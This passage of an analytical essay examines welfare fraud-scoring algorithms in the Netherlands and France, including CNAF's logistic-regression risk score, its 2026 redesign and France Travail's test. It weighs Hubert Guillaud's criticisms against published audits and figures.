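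| Facebook's discriminatory advertising tools | A "derisory" settlement of $115,000 in 2022 | The sum was the maximum penalty under the housing law in question |
| Compas, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending | White defendants more often got low-risk ratings than black ones | Among people who did not reoffend, Compas had rated 44.9 percent of black and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher risk |

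Of Guillaud's examples, Compas loses the most in summary. A difference in ratings could simply reflect a difference in reoffending, but the news organisation ProPublica had followed up the defendants and found a difference in errors, which is a much more serious charge. The system's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Guillaud's sentence does not mention this conflict between fairness measures, which Amsterdam also ran into.

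The Facebook case took six years from the first report to the settlement, so Guillaud has good grounds for calling audits slow. The welfare cases moved faster. Amsterdam ended its pilot within months of measuring the results, and Rotterdam suspended its model after external auditors criticised it. The cities may have acted sooner because they answer to councils and have no advertising revenue to protect. He is right about penalties, though, since the cities only stopped using their models. Amsterdam also gives some support to his worry about overuse, because the consultancy Deloitte approved Smart Check before it failed its live test.

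### The case for a model one can measure

Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model. If a critic persuades a city to drop its model, the caseworkers remain in charge, and Guillaud's arguments about calculation don't help the people those caseworkers wrongly suspect.

A model is also much easier to examine than a caseworker's judgment. The reporters could score the same Rotterdam resident first as a man and then as a woman, but a caseworker can't repeat a past decision with only the applicant's sex changed. Lighthouse Reports also helped build an interface that lets readers see how the score is produced. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register records that Amsterdam's Smart Check went out of use in September 2023 and lists the city's assessments of it, which covered data protection, human rights and ethics.

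This defence depends on someone taking the measurements and acting on them. Amsterdam did both, and still found that testing a correction on old files had given it false confidence about how the correction would work on new ones.

According to Gemeente.nu's *CPB* (2026), the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) considers that standard econometric methods can reliably measure an algorithm's effects on society. But it adds that good predictions do not guarantee better outcomes, which also depend on what officials decide and what they then do to people. An evaluation based on this view would measure how many weeks families waited for their money as well as the overpayments found. That is close to how Guillaud would judge a welfare office, but it requires the kind of measurement he distrusts.

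Guillaud might still object that comparing a model with a caseworker is too narrow, because both are looking for fraud. In 2021 he reviewed the available remedies, including laws, technical limits, budget cuts and ethical assessments, and found them all insufficient. He said prohibition was the one remedy society had not tried much, but he was thinking of facial recognition and emotion recognition, and did not ask for a ban on welfare scores. Amnesty now asks for such a ban, and van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports that it wants agencies to stop using risk profiling immediately, without waiting for legislation.

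In Amsterdam, finer calculation exposed an unfairness that had gone unnoticed for years, which is enough to reject the idea that it never serves justice. The evidence doesn't show whether a city should put so much effort into looking for fraud. An office that trusts neither its model nor its caseworkers can also draw names at random, which gives everyone the same chance of being checked. Based on Rotterdam's figures, this would lead to about eleven more fruitless checks in every hundred than using the model.

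## What did Guillaud conclude about France, and does the comparison hold?

The 2021 interview with Berthier is the only text found in which Guillaud connects France and the Netherlands, and he does so only implicitly. He does not appear to have written about the algorithm that France Travail, the public employment service, was testing in 2026.

### What Guillaud has said about French systems

In the 2021 interview he argued that a state should keep its services apart, so that police and social workers, for example, cannot open children's school files. He went straight from Dubois's book on French benefit checks to the wrongly accused Dutch families, then warned that linking services could do more and more damage to civil liberties. The sequence suggests that the same could happen in France, but he did not say that French offices had made similar accusations.

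He made his other arguments about France without using a foreign case. He said France was using "le marteau des données pour écraser la mouche des fraudes sociales" (the hammer of data to crush the fly of welfare fraud). He also objected to recalculating housing benefit every three months, because people who depend on €150 or €200 a month need to be able to plan. He proposed calculating entitlements once a year, over the period that most favours the recipient.

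In a 2022 interview with Souveraine Tech, Guillaud complained that the CAF score was secret and had not been audited. He returned to public algorithms in his autumn 2026 article on Ben Green, but took his main examples from American cities.

### How CNAF turns a file into a score

CNAF has scored benefit recipients nationally since 2010. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine* describes the version it used from 2014 to 2020, a logistic regression with 33 variables. Each variable can take several values, such as having children or not, and each value carries a weight between −0.81 and +0.89. The software adds up a household's weights to get a raw score, *x*, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

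risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A raw score of 0 gives a risk score of 0.5. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so a weight of 0.5 raises a household's risk score from 0.50 to 0.62 if its raw score was 0, but only from 0.982 to 0.989 if its raw score was 4. The same fact can therefore determine whether one household is checked and make no difference to another.

CNAF sets the weights using households it has checked at random. This is an important advantage over Rotterdam, where many training cases were not chosen at random. It weakens Guillaud's general objection that such systems reproduce the prejudices in old data, although investigators may still judge similar files differently.

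### What the source code revealed

*CAF*, an overview by the French digital rights association La Quadrature du Net, draws on the code of two older versions of the scoring algorithm, in use from 2010 and 2014. The association found that low income, unemployment, reliance on minimum benefits, high rent relative to income and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised the score. Working while receiving the disability allowance AAH had one of the strongest effects. CNAF scored more than 32 million people every month, including recipients' partners and children.

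La Quadrature du Net calls this deliberate targeting of the poor. The code proves that the score rises with poverty, but it doesn't show what anyone intended. The association also offers a more ordinary explanation, that minimum benefits produce more overpayments because their rules are complicated. It quotes a CAF anti-fraud manager who wrote, years before the algorithm existed, that the benefits themselves generate the risk. It accuses CNAF's managers of knowing this and going ahead anyway.

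Well before the code came out, Dubois, Paris and Weill (2018) had found in *Des chiffres et des droits* that data mining in effect concentrated checks on people in precarious circumstances, so this part of Guillaud's criticism did not depend on the Rotterdam case.

### What Lighthouse and Le Monde tested

In June 2023 *Le Monde* asked CNAF for its code. The agency released the two older versions in full and the current one with most variable names blacked out. *Le Monde* and Lighthouse ran their main tests on the 2014 version and published the results that December.

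The reporters built profiles of recipients, fixed the defining characteristics of each one and varied everything else. A family with a stable income had an average risk score of 0.33. A person who worked and received a disability benefit averaged 0.66, above the 0.6 at which the reporters estimated high risk began.

Some of the weights made little sense. A recipient who had emailed the office within the past two months got a lower score. If the last email was three or four months old, the score went up, and at five months it went down again. The timing of the last email alone could push someone with a score of 0.52 over the threshold.

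The profile averages do not describe average French families, because the reporters gave the same weight to every raw score between a profile's lowest and highest possible values, whether or not any real household had it. They also acknowledged that they did not know how the variables correlate in practice. For instance, having a teenage child raises the score and being over 34 lowers it, but most parents of teenagers are over 34. The order of the profiles is probably still right. In CNAF's own analysis of its 2015 investigations, single-parent families' share of investigations was more than double their share of recipients, which is firmer evidence of a disparity.

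### CNAF's reply and the results of its checks

CNAF told the reporters that its aim was to classify files by complexity, not to establish a risk score. It said the variables were statistically justified and free of discriminatory intent, but did not supply the evidence. In a written reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government likewise described the tool as part of the effort against errors, whether fraudulent or not. CNAF's director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed that the agency had never audited any of its models for bias, so Guillaud was correct on this point when he complained in 2022.

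The agency also released results for more than 700,000 investigations that the model had triggered since 2019. The household had to repay money in 35 percent of them, and CNAF owed the household money in 17 percent. Random checks in 2016 and 2017 had found money to reclaim from about 15 percent of households, so the model more than doubled the hit rate, a bigger improvement than Rotterdam's model achieved. The comparison with random checks is approximate because the years differ.

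These results also show that a French risk score is not a literal probability. According to CNAF's figures, 89 percent of the people flagged scored 0.6 or higher. If 0.6 meant a 60 percent chance of an overpayment, more than half of the checks should have found one.

The older ways of choosing people for home visits were not neutral either. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Family Branch of the French Welfare System*, most visits used to follow a report from a body such as the police, or a decision to target a category of recipients such as students.

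### The model of January 2026

CNAF rebuilt its model in 2025 and began using the new one in January 2026, with an ethics committee advising on it. Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) lists the variables and their effects. The model is designed to detect overpayments that total at least €600 and last at least six months. Lighthouse had described the same target as €600 or more *a month*, probably a misreading, since CNAF equates the threshold with about €100 a month.

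The new version consists of two formulas. One has 17 variables and covers the period before CNAF began filling in recipients' income declarations with data from employers and other agencies. The other has 11 variables and covers the period since. CNAF will drop the first formula in March 2027.

The analysts left out nationality, gender, address, earlier checks and nearly all data on contacts with the office, including the emails. They considered disability benefits but dropped them during statistical selection. They used 12,000 randomly checked files, of which 18 percent had an overpayment of the kind they were looking for. The following figures are for some groups in that sample, with each characteristic's effect in the newer formula.

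| Household | Share with a long, large overpayment | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| No in-work benefit (*prime d'activité*) | 11% | × 1 |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 42% | × 2.6 |
| A child over 19 at home | 32% | × 2.1 |
| No income | 15% | × 1 |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 4% | × 0.4 |
| File managed by a legal guardian | 6% | × 0.3 |

The odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A household with a score of 0.2 has odds of 0.25. Multiplying these by 2.6 gives odds of 0.65, which correspond to a score of about 0.39.

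The random checks support CNAF's claim that overpayments are more common in some of the groups it scores highly. They also cast some doubt on the idea that the model targets the very poorest. Households with no income have fewer large overpayments than those with a small and changing income, and CNAF says that random selection would lead to more checks on households with no income than the model does.

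But the figures also support Guillaud's complaint about constant recalculation. CNAF attributes errors in the in-work benefit partly to the quarterly declarations and reviews, and to confusion over which income to declare. The state writes rules that low-wage workers find hard to follow, then checks those workers more often because they make mistakes.

Pre-filled declarations should remove many of these mistakes, and they resemble the automated help Guillaud asked for in 2021. CNAF also uses its data to find people who may be missing out on benefits, particularly the in-work benefit, which partly answers his question about why nobody builds such systems. But CNAF plans to use some of the staff time saved by pre-filling for more checks based on the score.

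One new variable multiplies the odds by 2.9 if a recipient corrects the pre-filled income downwards in at least two declarations, by more than €150 a month on average, and the specialist unit has not dealt with the corrections. Some of these recipients will be hiding income and others will be correcting an employer's error, but the formula cannot distinguish between them.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

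In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to strike down the scoring system. They argued that it processed far too much personal data and discriminated against people in precarious circumstances. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

CNAF has since replaced the model they challenged. For current recipients, this greatly weakens the objections to giving disabled workers higher scores and to monitoring contacts with the office, but not the objection to scoring nearly half the population every month. The Dutch SyRI judgment is also a weaker precedent than it was in 2024, because it relied heavily on the Dutch state's secrecy about its model, and CNAF has now published its own model's variables and their effects.

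### The test at France Travail

On 20 July 2026, La Quadrature du Net revealed a second French system, an algorithm that France Travail was testing to choose which jobseekers to check. Jonniaux's *France Travail utilise un algorithme IA pour repérer et contrôler les chômeurs* (2026) reports that it sorts files using 26 criteria and was trained on 60,000 earlier checks. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026) puts the test at about 7,000 files. France Travail's predecessor, Pôle emploi, had assured La Quadrature du Net that it used algorithms only to detect scams such as identity theft, not to check people's search for work.

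The widely repeated figure of more than six million people profiled every month is a projection. Leclerc (2026) explains in *France Travail utilise désormais un algorithme pour noter chaque demandeur d'emploi* that it depends on including recipients of RSA, the minimum income benefit.

France Travail's algorithm may turn out to resemble Rotterdam's more than CNAF's does. An overpayment can be measured in euros, but whether someone has looked hard enough for work is partly an official's opinion. If officials chose the 60,000 earlier cases because they already suspected those people, the algorithm will also have learned whom officials tend to suspect.

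### France beside the Netherlands

| | Netherlands | France |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | An indicator in the tax authority's model | Left out of CNAF's 2026 model |
| Scale | About 30,000 people scored in Rotterdam | 13.8 million households scored |
| After a flag | Document checks and home visits; tax officials stopped some families' payments before investigating | Document checks and home visits; associations report improper suspensions |
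| Repayment | The whole childcare benefit, until 2019 | The amount overpaid |
| Code | Rotterdam released its code and model file | CNAF released old code and published the new variables and their effects |
| Bias testing | Amsterdam counted wrongful flags by group | CNAF examined who gets high scores |

The difference over nationality is the clearest reason not to treat CNAF's case as a repeat of the Dutch scandal. Guillaud's sentence on the Dutch families did not mention nationality, so his warning does not depend on that similarity. The figures CNAF has published neither support nor refute his broader remark that AI can turn out racist. Other variables may still act as a proxy for nationality, and CNAF has only promised to monitor how often its offices check foreign nationals.

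France scores several hundred times as many people as Rotterdam did, but a French recipient's score is less likely to lead to a check. In 2024 French offices made 166,000 such checks, or about one for every 83 households, while Rotterdam investigated about one recipient in 30 each year. Guillaud's concern about whether the checks are proportionate still applies, because France analyses millions of people's data every month to find the few whom investigators will contact.

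For those few, the two countries look alike. Lighthouse Reports' *France’s Digital Inquisition* describes French investigators questioning neighbours and going through bank records. Le Monde's *Une mère isolée et précaire fragilisée par un contrôle ciblé* (2023) follows Juliette, a single mother who received a letter in January 2023 announcing an inspector's visit. She had accepted money from her family to visit her dying father, and the inspector concluded that she owed thousands of euros. Le Monde reported that the score triggered nearly 70 percent of home checks. CNAF put the share at 46 percent in 2024. But CNAF also states that a third of that year's 166,000 score-based checks took place on site, which would imply a share of about 60 percent.

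Guillaud's 2022 claim about suspended benefits came from an association that supports struggling recipients, so the suspension rate among everyone checked may be much lower. The claim still matters because suspending a family's income before establishing the facts was one of the worst things Dutch officials did.

The comparison with the Dutch childcare scandal is weakest on repayment. A French family that received €100 too much owes €100, whereas the Dutch all-or-nothing rule could make a family repay its entire allowance. French debts can still be heavy when an error has lasted for years, and offices can deduct them from other benefits. Guillaud's example gives reason to fear wrongful accusations in France, but not debts on the Dutch scale.

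Guillaud's complaint that the code was secret was fair in 2022 but is now partly out of date. Anyone can read how the 2026 formula works, but when Lighthouse published its investigation, recipients could get their own scores only through a formal data request.

CNAF has also begun to test for bias. It examined which groups were over-represented among the highest scores and concluded that its criteria were justified, but its presentation gives no figures by group. Amsterdam went further and counted how often it wrongly flagged people in each group. CNAF could do the same with the 6,000 files it checks at random every year, because it knows both the score and the true result for each household.

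A French case that does not involve the score supports Guillaud's fear of linked files. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a legal challenge to the agreements under which police can ask for CAF checks through local anti-fraud committees. These agreements come close to the mixing of powers he warned about in 2021, and are better evidence for it than the Dutch scandal. But the pre-filled declarations also depend on linked files, and they should spare many families an overpayment.
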